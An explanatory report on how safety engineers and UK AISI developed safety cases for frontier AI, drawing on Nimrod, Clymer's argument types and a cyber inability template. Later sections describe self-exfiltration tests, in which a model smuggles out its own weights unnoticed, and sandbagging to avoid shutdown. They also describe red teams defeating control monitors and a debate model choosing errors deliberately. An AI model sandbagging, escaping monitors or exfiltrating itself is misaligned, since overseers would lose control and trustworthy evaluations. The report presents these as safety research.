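# How safety-critical assurance researchers and AI safety institutes have worked together since 2023

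## Safety engineers, AI safety institutes and the safety case

Safety-critical assurance is the branch of engineering that aims to show that a machine which could kill people is safe enough to use. It covers aircraft, railways, nuclear plants, medical devices and, more recently, self-driving cars. Since late 2023, governments have founded AI safety institutes to test and study frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The two groups have worked together mainly on safety cases. A safety case is an argument that sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry has had safety cases since 1965. AI researchers took up the idea in earnest only in 2024.

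### Two professions

Assurance means giving justified confidence that a system has some property, such as safety. An assurance specialist is trained to build or review safety arguments for safety-critical systems. Feakins and colleagues include engineering, how people behave in teams, organisational culture and the construction of arguments among the field's subjects. They work at the University of York, one of the field's main academic centres, where the SAINTS doctoral training centre now prepares researchers to work on safe AI systems. Practitioners also have to know the standards of a particular industry, such as EN 50129 for railways, which requires a safety case. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, notes that ISO 26262 also requires one for cars.

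In Britain, a nuclear site's licence requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) explains how inspectors should judge these cases. Inspectors expect a valid case at each stage of a plant's life, from design through construction and operation to decommissioning. Each case must show that the operator has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. If the argument fails, the regulator can withhold permission to proceed.

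"Safety institute" here means any government body that tests or studies advanced AI, whatever its official name. Britain's, UK AISI, opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. It drew many of its technical staff from machine-learning research, which trains people to run experiments and report measurements. UK AISI tests models and advises government, but it does not license models. The company that built a model decides whether to release it, so the institute's findings have an effect only as far as they persuade a developer or a minister.

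### The parts of a safety case

Engineers use the term "safety case" in a narrow and a wide sense. In the narrow sense, it is the argument that a system is safe. In the wide sense, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation uses, it is all the documents that an operator assembles to demonstrate safety. The distinction matters because much of the trouble with safety cases has come from people producing the documents but neglecting the argument.

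One common way to write the argument down is claims, arguments, evidence (CAE), a notation from the British consultancy Adelard. A claim, in Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, is a statement that can be true or false. An argument describes the approach that supports the claim, and evidence is a reference to something like a test report or a design document. Take a railway signal (the example is invented and much too small to be real):

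- Claim: the signal does not show green while a train occupies the track ahead.
- Argument: a wrong green can arise in two ways, so take them one at a time. Either the detector misses a train, or the interlocking, the logic that sets signals from the detectors' readings, commands green although the detector reports a train.
- Sub-claim 1: the detector does not miss trains. Evidence: test runs with every type of train on the line, and a circuit design in which a broken wire reads as "train present".
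- Sub-claim 2: the interlocking never commands green while the detector reports a train. Evidence: the record of a check on every combination of inputs.

The test runs show only that the detector noticed certain trains on certain days. The argument is needed to connect them to the top claim, and it assumes that there are only two ways to get a wrong green. None of the listed tests checks that assumption. Adelard recommends stating the argument, but lets authors leave it out where the link between claim and evidence is obvious to the intended readers, as under the two sub-claims above.

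The other common notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which was developed at York. It is more widely used than CAE, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), and has its own published standard. Their diagrams differ mostly in the shapes of the boxes and the direction of the arrows. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, sees a bigger difference in emphasis, with CAE putting more weight on the written justification of each step and GSN on the overall structure.

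### Nimrod, and the objection from confirmation bias

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe, a danger that dated back to design decisions of the 1960s. The aircraft had a safety case that was only a year or two old. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), written for the government, established that BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up the safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

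In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Charles Haddon-Cave (2017), the lawyer who led that inquiry, went over the failure again for an audience of nuclear engineers. He says the safety case took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds, but nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft helped write it, and very few of them knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. It left 40 per cent of the risks open or badly mitigated, including the fatal one, and did not deal with the lack of a fire suppression system in the bay where the fire started.

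Haddon-Cave thought the problems went well beyond one aircraft. He listed a dozen faults in military safety cases, including excessive length, routine outsourcing, and audits that checked the process but ignored the substance. One fault was more fundamental than bad management. The cases were written to argue that a platform was safe, rather than to find out what might make it unsafe, and so became self-fulfilling prophecies. He called the result "paper safety".

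Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the safety case, which he called invaluable when properly used. He wanted the services to write it in-house and keep it short, with a large role for front-line crews and engineers. He also wanted to rename it the "risk case" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. In December 2009, the statement *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) noted that the ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases for British military aircraft, now has a chapter on safety-case pitfalls that uses Nimrod as its specific example.

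Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached a harsher conclusion in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, which circulated from 2011 and is listed in the university's archive as Leveson (2016). Her best-known objection is that the format invites confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support for what one already believes. Someone whose task is to argue that a system is safe will collect evidence that it is, and the regulator who reads the resulting case may start to think the same way. If she is right, hiring more careful writers will not solve the problem, because the task itself creates the bias.

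Safety engineers disagree about how much damage confirmation bias does. Hobbs reports research in which it proved extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias. In *NYTimes*, a thread on a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2014) asked why, if the bias is such a problem, the engineers who certify civil aircraft do not suffer from it "in spades". His question has some force, because every method of approval requires somebody to agree that a thing is safe, but it does not show that those engineers are free of the bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases and reject some criticisms as based on false premises, such as that developers only ever write the case at the end, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk.

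The usual reply is to have independent reviewers look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. Rushby observes that people are poor critics of their own arguments but rather good critics of other people's. The safety case for the railway signal has at least two defeaters. Rust on a little-used line can insulate the wheels from the rails, so an electrical track detector may miss a train that it caught in every test. A fault in the lamp unit could also light the green lamp with no command from the interlocking. This is a third way to get a wrong green, which breaks the argument that there were only two. The team then has to repair the case or change the signal. Rushby later made the search for defeaters a central part of Assurance 2.0, a method he developed with Robin Bloomfield.

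It is less clear how far the reply succeeds. Nimrod had an independent adviser, but the fatal risk still got through. Rushby treats that case as malpractice, essentially a failure to disclose known hazards, and from then on assumes that management has proper control of the evidence. That is a large assumption in an industry where the developer holds nearly all of the evidence. Safety cases have been used for a long time, but the cross-industry review by Sujan and others (2016) cites studies that found little evidence that they are effective as a tool for regulators. AI researchers were therefore borrowing a respected method whose practitioners still disagreed about how well it works.

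### What a capability test leaves open

AI safety institutes had a reason to borrow the safety case from safety engineers. Suppose a model fails 18 of 20 hacking exercises. The score does not show whether the exercises resemble a real attack, or whether a determined user with better software around the model could have got it to pass 15 of them. Nor does it show how much risk is acceptable or what other protections the company has. Someone has to answer these questions before the result can inform a decision to release the model, and without a safety case the answers tend to go unwritten. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly advises auditors to review companies' own safety analyses, including formal safety cases, as well as the raw evaluation results.

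*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) did more than any other paper to bring the format to AI. Clymer and colleagues complained that calls for developers to prove their systems safe had left the required evidence vague, and asked what assumptions lay behind the tests then in use. They proposed a six-step procedure in which the developer defines the whole system and its setting, names the outcomes it must not cause, justifies its assumptions about the setting, divides the system into parts, assesses each part, and then assesses how the parts could cause harm together. They modelled this on failure modes and effects analysis, an older engineering technique for working out how a component's failure could spread. They define safety narrowly, as avoiding catastrophes such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The developer has to put the probability of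 a catastrophe below a threshold, such as 0.1 per cent.

The paper is best known for sorting the possible arguments into four types:

- An inability argument holds that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm in any realistic setting.
- A control argument holds that the model could not cause the harm given the restrictions around it, such as monitoring.
- A trustworthiness argument holds that the model could cause the harm but reliably behaves as its developers intend.
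- A deference argument holds that the model is safe because a credible AI adviser judges it so.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as models grew stronger, because each type of argument stops working at some level of capability. The first, inability, is the closest to what testers already did. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, works out how someone could use the model to cause the harm, then designs proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the dangerous activity. If the model fails these tasks even after extra training meant to bring out the skill, the developer argues that it could not carry out the real activity. The inference holds only if the red team has thought of roughly everything that real attackers would, and Clymer and colleagues admit that this is hard to justify.

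Citing both Leveson and the Nimrod inquiry, they also recommended that regulators review a "risk case" alongside every safety case. Outside experts would write the risk case, and the two sides would argue before a decision, putting the AI system "on trial". Haddon-Cave had used "risk case" as a better name for the operator's own document. Having outside experts argue against the system answers Leveson's objection more directly than a change of name does, though someone has to pay them.

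Feakins and colleagues report that UK AISI made safety cases a research agenda in 2024, and its researchers built directly on the argument types in Clymer's paper. An international report on AI safety and the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, both used Clymer's paper to define "safety case".

### Grades of contact

None of this required an AI researcher to meet a safety engineer. "Collaboration" can mean a shared payroll or a footnote, and the evidence for it comes in roughly six grades, strongest first:

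1. Employment. An institute hires an assurance specialist, who can then shape its work from inside.
2. Co-authorship. People from both groups sign the same paper and answer for what it argues.
3. Funding. An institute pays for assurance research, which proves interest in the topic but not that anyone at the institute used the results.
4. A joint meeting. The two sides heard each other, and perhaps nothing more.
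5. An acknowledgement. Authors thank someone for comments, and readers cannot tell whether they took the advice.
6. One-sided reuse. One group cites, adapts or criticises the other's published work with no documented contact at all.

The 2024 paper belongs in the last grade. Its four authors list affiliations with Columbia, Harvard, Cambridge and the Center for AI Policy, and the 14 people they thank include none of the safety engineers they cite. They first argue for safety cases on the grounds that six British industries use them, citing the review by Sujan and others. Ibrahim Habli of York co-wrote that review and, two years after the 2024 paper, joined Feakins and colleagues in a critique of how the AI researchers had used safety cases.

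## How the UK institute recruited, consulted and funded assurance specialists

UK AISI took up safety cases in 2024 because it expected capability tests to stop being enough. Its research director, Geoffrey Irving, explained why in *Safety cases at AISI* (2024). Models at the time were too weak to cause certain severe harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so a developer could defend a release by showing what its model could not do. The developer of a much more capable model might need a different argument and different evidence, and Irving wanted researchers to start working these out well before anyone had to rely on them.

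Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already written safety cases into their plans. Anthropic had included "affirmative cases" in its outline of the rules for a future, more dangerous class of model, and one of Google DeepMind's levels of protection called for a safety case that a red team had validated. Irving welcomed both plans but thought nobody could yet write a full case for models much more advanced than those of 2024.

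### Sketches of safety cases

The institute therefore planned to write sketches. A sketch is a best guess at the claims, arguments and evidence that would support one safety method, including guesses about experiments that nobody has run. Irving's example was AI control, which relies on restricting and monitoring a model. A sketch of a control case would have to describe where the model runs, which mechanisms contain it and what the red team may do, including whether the team may keep refining its jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. He thought this much detail would make holes easier to find. But a sketch full of guesses fits few systems. A template, such as those that engineers had already written for autonomous systems, applies to more systems in less depth. Irving wanted both sketches and templates.

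A British nuclear operator writes a safety case to get permission, which UK AISI cannot give. Irving instead wanted to use safety cases to find gaps in the argument, because each gap showed what research was needed before more capable models arrived. Nuclear engineers also write cases for plants that do not exist yet, but they know the physics and have failure records for many of the parts. Irving admitted that nobody should expect high confidence from a sketch in 2024.

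Irving kept some of the older practice. He took his definition of a safety case from the Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which requires the case to be compelling, comprehensible and valid for a given application in a given environment. He also asked for negative evidence, such as a red team's failure to break a safety measure. He wanted this backed by a separate argument that the red team was capable and had good reason to try hard, since a weak or friendly team might find nothing even if the measure were flawed. His request for negative evidence resembles the search for defeaters that assurance specialists recommend to counter confirmation bias.

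He was more doubtful about notation. GSN and CAE offered a standard way to write down incomplete arguments, but he was not sure how much structure suited AI. He expected most of the crucial details to depend on scientific debate about experiments, regardless of the diagram. The Nimrod inquiry partly supports his view, though writing an argument down can still expose a bad step, as it did with the railway signal.

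UK AISI's first template, on cyber attacks, also left some of the usual content for later. When the institute introduced it, it conceded that a full case would need arguments about the developer's safety culture and the knowledge and training of its staff. This was a large omission, since Feakins and colleagues count organisational culture among the main subjects of safety assurance.

### From research plans to company decisions

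By early 2025 the institute was also considering how companies could use safety cases immediately. In *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025) argued that safety cases could help demonstrate safety to decision-makers and support the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies had made these commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, each promising to publish a safety framework, a company-wide plan for measuring and limiting severe risks. A safety case would show how well a particular system complied with that plan.

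Three of the four authors described the procedure with Tammy Masterson in a companion post, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*. A writer sends the case to a red team, which either returns it with comments or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also send it back. In the post's hypothetical examples, engineers consult the case while deciding whether to train a model to refuse questions about stealing money from a bank, and a response team opens it after somebody posts a new jailbreak on social media. If the case already covers that possibility, the team can use it to judge whether the existing safeguards are good enough.

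They expected safety cases to be most useful inside companies for the time being. This is weaker than the nuclear arrangement because the same firm may employ the writer, the red team and the decision-maker. A developer could send the case to an outside red team, as the post suggests, but the procedure does not require this.

Buhl, Hilton and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to write a full and correct safety case for frontier AI. They did not know how to word the top claim, which notation works best, how to quantify confidence in an argument, or how far an argument about one system applies to another. Assurance specialists had been publishing on notation and confidence for well over a decade, so the institute had an obvious reason to bring some of them in.

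### Partners, an advertisement and author lists

In his 2024 post, Irving wrote that UK AISI was already working on sketches with two unnamed frontier AI companies and three research groups. Apollo Research was working on evaluations that look inside a model, Redwood Research on AI control, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a policy research organisation, on types of evidence. Another unnamed organisation was looking at automated safety research. Irving wrote separately that the institute was "talking with" a variety of researchers in system safety and related fields such as forecasting, but he named none of them. Such talks are weaker evidence of collaboration than a joint meeting, because outsiders cannot tell who took part or what resulted.

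Irving also announced that the institute was hiring, starting with machine learning scientists. They would work on the strategy and structure of the sketches as well as the technical detail. Expertise on the sociotechnical side of safety cases would come later.

UK AISI advertised for such a scientist with a deadline of 29 September 2024, offering between £65,000 and £145,000 depending on seniority. The description of a good candidate is almost entirely about AI. It includes machine learning research in industry or academia, a thorough understanding of large language models and, ideally, prominent papers at the main machine learning conferences. The formal selection criteria list eight areas of required skill or knowledge, one of which is "safety cases or safety systems knowledge". Two others are knowledge of how frontier models are built and knowledge of how they are trained.

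The criterion on safety systems shows that the institute wanted its scientists to know something about the older field. It did not require experience of certifying a product, applying an industry standard or dealing with a regulator. An engineer with twenty years in railway signalling could easily have met it but struggled with the two criteria on frontier models. The criteria show that UK AISI was looking first for specialists in frontier models, though they don't establish whom it hired.

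People from the same places wrote the institute's papers. The cyber template and the paper by Hilton and colleagues have seven authors between them: Arthur Goemans, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jonas Schuett, Tomek Korbak, Jessica Wang, Benjamin Hilton and Irving. In 2018, Irving and two other AI researchers had proposed an AI safety method called debate. Buhl and Schuett had also written on safety cases at GovAI. None of the seven is among the assurance specialists whose work the programme relied on, such as Tim Kelly, Robin Bloomfield or Philip Koopman.

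Neither the advertisement nor these papers identify an assurance specialist as an employee or co-author, the two strongest grades of contact. The author lists could miss specialists, because a contractor or civil servant may shape a paper without being named, and an author's affiliation is weak evidence of earlier training.

### Who should write and review a case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of who should do what. GovAI researchers, working outside government, published it a few months before the paper by Hilton and colleagues. They divided the work among three parties. The developer produces the safety case, an independent reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as the company's board or a regulator acts on it. Within a company, they suggested that a designated team write the case, a separate review team approve it, and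 senior management decide.

They leaned on older industries for their main warning. A capable reviewer is essential, they wrote, because errors and confirmation bias can otherwise do serious damage, and they cited Haddon-Cave and Leveson for this. They thought the danger might be even greater for frontier AI, where the technology is new and the reviewer has to rely more on judgement. A good reviewer would have:

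- expertise in both frontier AI and risk assessment
- enough time to go through the case in depth
- the power to demand information
- access to the model itself

Few bodies have the independence, time and expertise that a review needs. An ethics board may be independent but have little time and little hands-on knowledge of the models. A company's own safety team knows the models but is less independent. A regulator can be independent and still struggle to attract experts, so Buhl and colleagues suggested that governments might have to pay more than their usual salaries. UK AISI was already offering good salaries by then, but to people who knew frontier models. The kind of review body that Buhl and colleagues described would need risk assessors just as much.

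Outside organisations could supply evidence, such as an audit of the company's management. They could also answer particular questions for the reviewer, for instance by repeating a test, or review the entire case. Another option was to write the opposing "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues had proposed. Buhl and colleagues did not want developers to wait for this help. They treated outside involvement as something for a mature system, so the early cases would have the fewest independent readers when methods were least reliable. To address that risk, they told decision-makers not to rely on the early cases. Provisional review bodies could practise by giving advice and take on real powers later.

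Buhl and colleagues also asked whether governments should ask for safety cases or write fixed rules instead. Rules are public and easier to enforce consistently. A safety case depends on the regulator's judgement, so there is more risk that the regulator will favour some companies or accept a bad case. But a regulator who writes rules has to know which precautions work, and the rules may soon be out of date. Buhl and colleagues favoured safety cases for frontier AI because the technology changes quickly, the developers know more than the regulators, and there are only a few companies, most of which can afford to produce them. They said the two approaches could be combined, with rules replacing safety cases in areas that people understand better.

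Buhl and colleagues briefly outlined a safety case for an imaginary model. Its objective was to keep the yearly probability of the system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below 10<sup>-7</sup>, or one such event in ten million years of operation. The supporting evidence included capability tests, expert opinion, red-team reports and forecasts of how much later improvements could increase the model's capabilities. None of these can measure such a small probability, and Buhl and colleagues did not claim that the outline would be sufficient. They expected early cases to use looser, qualitative objectives, or stand-ins such as capability thresholds.

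The paper draws on safety engineering much more than Clymer's did. Its definition of an argument comes from GSN, its account of scope from Kelly, and its advice on keeping a case up to date from Koopman, an engineer who writes about self-driving cars. On this report's scale of contact, it counts as careful one-sided reuse, because its acknowledgements name 22 people, including Hilton and Goemans, but none of the safety engineers in its bibliography.

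### The conference of November 2024

UK AISI and GovAI brought the two groups closer together at an invitation-only conference on safety frameworks, held for about 100 people in the San Francisco Bay Area on 21 and 22 November 2024. In its call for papers, *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024), the institute asked what AI companies could learn from other industries about improving the frameworks and about managing risk inside a company, but it did not ask about safety cases.

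The conference was primarily for employees of the companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, and secondarily for researchers in related areas, such as experts in risk modelling. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the institute's parent ministry, said this in September 2024 in response to a Freedom of Information request from a member of the public about how the guests were chosen. It refused to name anyone it had invited, on data protection grounds. People without an invitation could write in to request one.

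At least two assurance specialists, Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and Rushby of SRI International, a research institute in California, contributed a paper to the conference proceedings. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, dated 16 December 2024, explained how engineers establish the safety of traditional critical systems, such as aircraft flight control, and considered how that perspective could contribute to AI safety frameworks. Bloomfield and Rushby also developed Assurance 2.0.

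UK AISI asked the people it had invited for papers, and two senior figures in safety assurance, Bloomfield and Rushby, supplied one for the proceedings. This is the firmest evidence of direct contact in the institute's early programme. The institute did not co-author the paper, however, and the paper alone cannot show whether anyone there changed a plan after reading it. By the paper's date, 16 December, the institute had already published its first template, on 12 December, and GovAI had published its account of who should review a case.

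There is less evidence of other meetings. UK AISI listed organising workshops among the duties of the scientist it was recruiting in 2024, but neither Irving's post nor the companion post of 2025 describes a workshop with assurance specialists. Neither post mentions SAFECOMP, a long-running conference on computer safety, or the Safety-Critical Systems Club, the British body that publishes the GSN standard. Members of the club have been discussing AI independently. At one club seminar, Ollie James-Knight of SQEP talked about using large language models in safety work, including on assurance cases, which he described as slow and expensive to produce. His talk concerned AI as a tool for engineers, which is a different problem from the one UK AISI was working on.

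### Grants

Some of the institute's money did reach an engineering department, at the University of Cambridge. The university advertised a research post, *Research Assistant/Associate in Ethics and Safety of Artificial Intelligence Systems in the Public Sector*, funded by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council "through the AI Safety Institute". The project is about how local councils can govern their use of AI in decisions about cities. It deals with safety in a broad social sense, and the advertisement does not connect it with safety cases.

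Larger funds followed, including UK AISI's Challenge Fund, with grants of up to £200,000 for academics and non-profit organisations. *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* describes the research UK AISI hoped to see on safeguards against misuse, AI control, and alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend), but does not mention safety cases. *Research Areas in AI Control* (Stastny, Korbak and colleagues, 2025) describes another fund, the Alignment Project, as worth more than £15 million, with money from governments, industry, venture capital and philanthropy.

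In *Our priority research areas*, UK AISI set two questions for applicants to the Alignment Project: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. An assurance specialist could write a proposal on either, but both are about inventing protections. Assurance specialists usually judge whether a protection is good enough, and the institute did not make that a separate question.

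None of these announcements records a grant to an established assurance group, though one may have won a grant, since the announcements do not list every winner. The government also funded assurance research on AI separately from the institute, through York's SAINTS centre, a doctoral training centre of UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder.

### After the change of name

UK AISI changed its name on 14 February 2025, four days after it published the paper by Hilton and colleagues. UKAuthority, a news site on public-sector technology, linked the new name to a focus on serious risks with security implications, and noted a growing emphasis on technical solutions. The institute now wanted to recruit scientists and engineers for teams on safeguards, control and alignment.

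Work on safety cases continued after that point. *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, contains UK AISI's most specific account of borrowing from safety engineering. Its Autonomous Systems team, which studies the risk of AI acting without meaningful human oversight, had adapted two kinds of hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could lead to harm. The agenda names nuclear power and aviation as industries that use them.

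Fault tree analysis starts from an event that must not happen and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it. In an invented example, the event is a model copying itself to a server outside the company. The model would need access to its own weights (the numbers that make it up), a route out of the company's network, and a monitor that misses the transfer. Blocking any one of these prevents the event. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the people and mechanisms that control a system, and examines how each of their actions could become unsafe, for example by coming too late. Nancy Leveson, the best-known critic of safety cases, developed STPA, so the institute was now drawing on her work too.

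The team combined these methods with what it learned from developers about their current and planned controls. It then used safety case sketches to look for gaps, in particular for future AI capabilities that would make a control useless, and built tests for those capabilities. These included a set of 50 tasks that test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one, the model must smuggle out a set of weights while completing a legitimate job, without another model noticing.

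An aviation engineer would recognise much of this sequence, but it is unclear from the agenda who adapted the methods or whether they had training in them. AISI described its technical staff as experts in machine learning, engineering, AI safety and governance, and in risk areas such as cybersecurity, biology and social science. "Engineering" could mean aircraft engineering or software development. AISI named AI companies, research organisations, universities and security bodies, including the National Cyber Security Centre, as partners, but did not name a safety regulator.

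The Alignment Team went further in turning the safety case into a planning tool. In *UK AISI's Alignment Team: Research Agenda* (2025), its members proposed to break each promising alignment method into a sketch, leave holes where the evidence was missing, and find specialists to fill them. They began with debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge and training rewards the winner. The hope is that honest, accurate answers become the winning strategy. A developer who relied on the method would have to defend four claims:

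- Training has taught the systems to play the game well.
- The game rewards correct answers when the systems play it well.
- The systems behave much the same after release as they did in training.
- Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

Each claim leads to research problems. For the second, the problem is what the team calls obfuscated arguments, where a dishonest system may quickly build an argument so tangled that an honest one would need an impractically long time to refute it. For the fourth, the problem is the errors that remain even if the theory guarantees a correct answer with probability 1 − ε, where ε is a small error rate. Standard learning theory treats these errors as random, but a sufficiently advanced model might choose to make them when a wrong answer would do the most damage. Many of the statistics that engineers use for failing equipment, such as a railway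 detector that misses a train, would not apply to such a model because they assume that failures are not chosen.

After finding these gaps, the team asked to hear from machine learning researchers, complexity theorists, game theorists, cognitive scientists, and people who could build datasets or run experiments with human subjects. It also welcomed anyone else with relevant work, which would include safety engineers, though it did not name them. The team had come to use the safety case to divide up AI research, and the gaps it found were mostly in mathematics and machine learning.

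Publication then slowed. An archived copy of UK AISI's list of safety case publications from 5 December 2025 has five entries. They are the cyber template from December 2024, a sketch on AI control from January 2025, the paper by Hilton and colleagues from February, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) from May, and an example case for safeguards against misuse from 5 June. The last two came out after the institute was renamed, so the renaming alone did not end the work. The emphasis on technical solutions is a likelier explanation for the gap that followed, because the same researchers could now work directly on controls and alignment methods, but the institute has not given a reason.

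By 2026, the clearest trace of the programme was in another job advertisement, this one for UK AISI's Control Red Team, with a deadline of 30 September. The team tries to defeat the monitors that AI companies use to catch misbehaving models, including monitors from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the advertisement, it grew out of the institute's "previous research into control evaluations and safety cases". It belongs to a wider red team of about a dozen people who have spent two years breaking developers' safeguards. They produce the negative evidence that Irving asked for in 2024, but a developer would still need someone to write the argument that this evidence is meant to test.

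## The cyber inability template

The first argument UK AISI published under its safety case programme was about hacking. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) showed how a developer could argue that a model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous. They chose cyber attacks because researchers already understood fairly well how these happen. They based the argument on inability because it is the simplest reason a system will not do something, and because developers were already relying on it. A company that releases a model after it scores badly on hacking tests is assuming that a model with such scores cannot do much damage. The template sets out the steps between the scores and that conclusion. Goemans and colleagues used CAE, whose diagrams they considered simpler than those of GSN.

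### The top claim

The top objective in the template's simplified diagram is "there is no unacceptable cyber risk". In the full template, this becomes the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if deployed. Above it is a broader claim that the system is safe overall, which the template does not develop. To support that claim, a developer would need similar arguments about other dangers, such as biological weapons and loss of control. The developer would also have to show that the list of dangers is complete and that several acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one.

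Goemans and colleagues set no numerical threshold for "unacceptable". GovAI's outline, published a month earlier in October 2024, had put a limit on the yearly probability of a catastrophe. Goemans and colleagues argued that nobody could reliably evaluate such limits for frontier AI, and that tying test scores to one would suggest a rigour that did not exist. They also left it to others to weigh a model's risks against its benefits. The AI Security Institute introduced the paper in a post, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, where it noted that governments were still working on the thresholds they had agreed to develop. A developer could therefore complete the whole template and still have no agreed standard for judging its top claim.

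The next step divides cyber attacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones, which only AI would make possible. Nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has imagined, so for novel attacks the developer promises to monitor how people use the model and what attackers are doing, revise the safety case if something new appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. The developer also provides evidence that it can keep these promises.

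Goemans and colleagues listed two defeaters for this half of the template: the damage could come faster than anyone can react, and a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product that is earning money. They left both unanswered, saying that a full case would need to deal with them. They also pointed out that nobody can take an open-source model offline once people have copied it. This half of the template is not strictly an inability argument, since it depends on what the company would do if the model turned out to be capable.

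### From an attacker to a test score

For conventional attacks, the paper works through one branch in full. It begins with a risk model, which combines an attacker, a method and a target. Attackers fall into seven tiers, from a novice with no technical skill to a well-resourced nation state. The example is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with no more than $1,000 and a few weeks to spend, who uses the AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure such as the water supply. The developer claims that the AI cannot raise this person to the next tier, a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience.

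Goemans and colleagues suggested that developers start with the "easiest" risk models, those that require the least skill, rather than test every combination of attacker, method and target. They reasoned that a system that cannot help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones. The developer has to support its choice with risk modelling by a respected outside body, or ask outsiders to check its own. This step fails if the developer's list of risk models omits an important attack, which could easily happen because governments keep some methods secret. Goemans and colleagues proposed working with national cybersecurity authorities to reduce this problem. They did not discuss another weakness, which is that "easiest" means easiest for people. A model may be poor at something a beginner can do but good at something that takes an expert years to learn.

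The developer cannot test the model by having it attack a real waterworks, so the next step replaces the attack with proxy tasks. The paper uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player exploits a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden string of characters, the flag. A computer can mark these automatically by checking the flag. One set tests whether the model can discover vulnerabilities, for instance by naming the file that contains one and then the faulty code inside it. Another set tests whether it can exploit them. The claim becomes that the model's help does not raise the data analyst's score to an apprentice's level on either set.

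Two further claims have to hold before this says anything about waterworks:

- The exercises predict success in a real attack. Evidence could be expert opinion, or a comparison between the exercises and the steps that a real attacker would take.
- The pass mark separates one tier of attacker from the next. The best evidence is an experiment in which data analysts and apprentices attempt the exercises with only an internet search to help them.

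Either claim can fail. Study volunteers do not share real criminals' motives or constraints. An evaluator whose employer wants to release the model may choose exercises the model is bad at. Scores on separate skills may also miss what the model can do when it combines them, a weakness that turned out to matter in 2026. Goemans and colleagues recommended outside checks on the choice of exercises, but simply assumed that good exercises and a good pass mark are enough together.

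The developer can then let the model work alone, have a person watch and give hints, or run a human uplift study, a randomised trial in which people attempt the exercises with and without the AI. An uplift study comes closest to answering the question about the data analyst, but it is expensive and hard to do well. Automated tests are also necessary because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent, a program that lets the model act on a computer by itself. The agent might do better than the same person typing questions into a chat window. Experts should review the choice of tests, because the inference fails if they overlook a way of using the model that real attackers would find.

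People can directly check only the claims at the bottom of the argument. One of the paper's examples is that the system did not score higher than the apprentice baseline on the vulnerability discovery exercises. The evidence for this claim is the score, preferably with an independent review to catch mistakes in how the test was run or marked.

A low score still does not prove inability, because elicitation, the work of getting the best performance out of a model, may have fallen short. The last part of the template covers two ways this can happen: prosaic underelicitation, where the evaluators do not try hard enough, and sandbagging, where the model does badly on purpose, for example to avoid a shutdown.

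Goemans and colleagues thought 2024 models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. Their main evidence against sandbagging was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further on examples of the task done well. They reasoned that a model could resist this training only after a sudden jump in capability, which developers could watch for by comparing successive models in the same family. They admitted that fine-tuning can also fail for ordinary reasons, such as examples that do not suit the model.

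### A model that needed better tools

Suppose a developer gives a model 40 exercises in finding vulnerabilities (the numbers are invented). Apprentices solve 16 on average. The model gets a short prompt and a basic command line, and solves none. The developer writes this up as an inability case and releases the model. Three weeks later, a hobbyist publishes free software that lets the model run a debugger, keep notes and try again after a mistake, and the model solves 20 of the exercises with it.

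Most of the safety case is still correct. The evaluators chose a realistic attacker and good exercises, and the model did score zero in the test they ran. The false sub-claim, C8.1 in the paper, is the one that rules out prosaic underelicitation. Without it, the score shows only how the model performed with a short prompt and a command line, not what an attacker could do. The top claim might still be true for some other reason, but this case no longer supports it.

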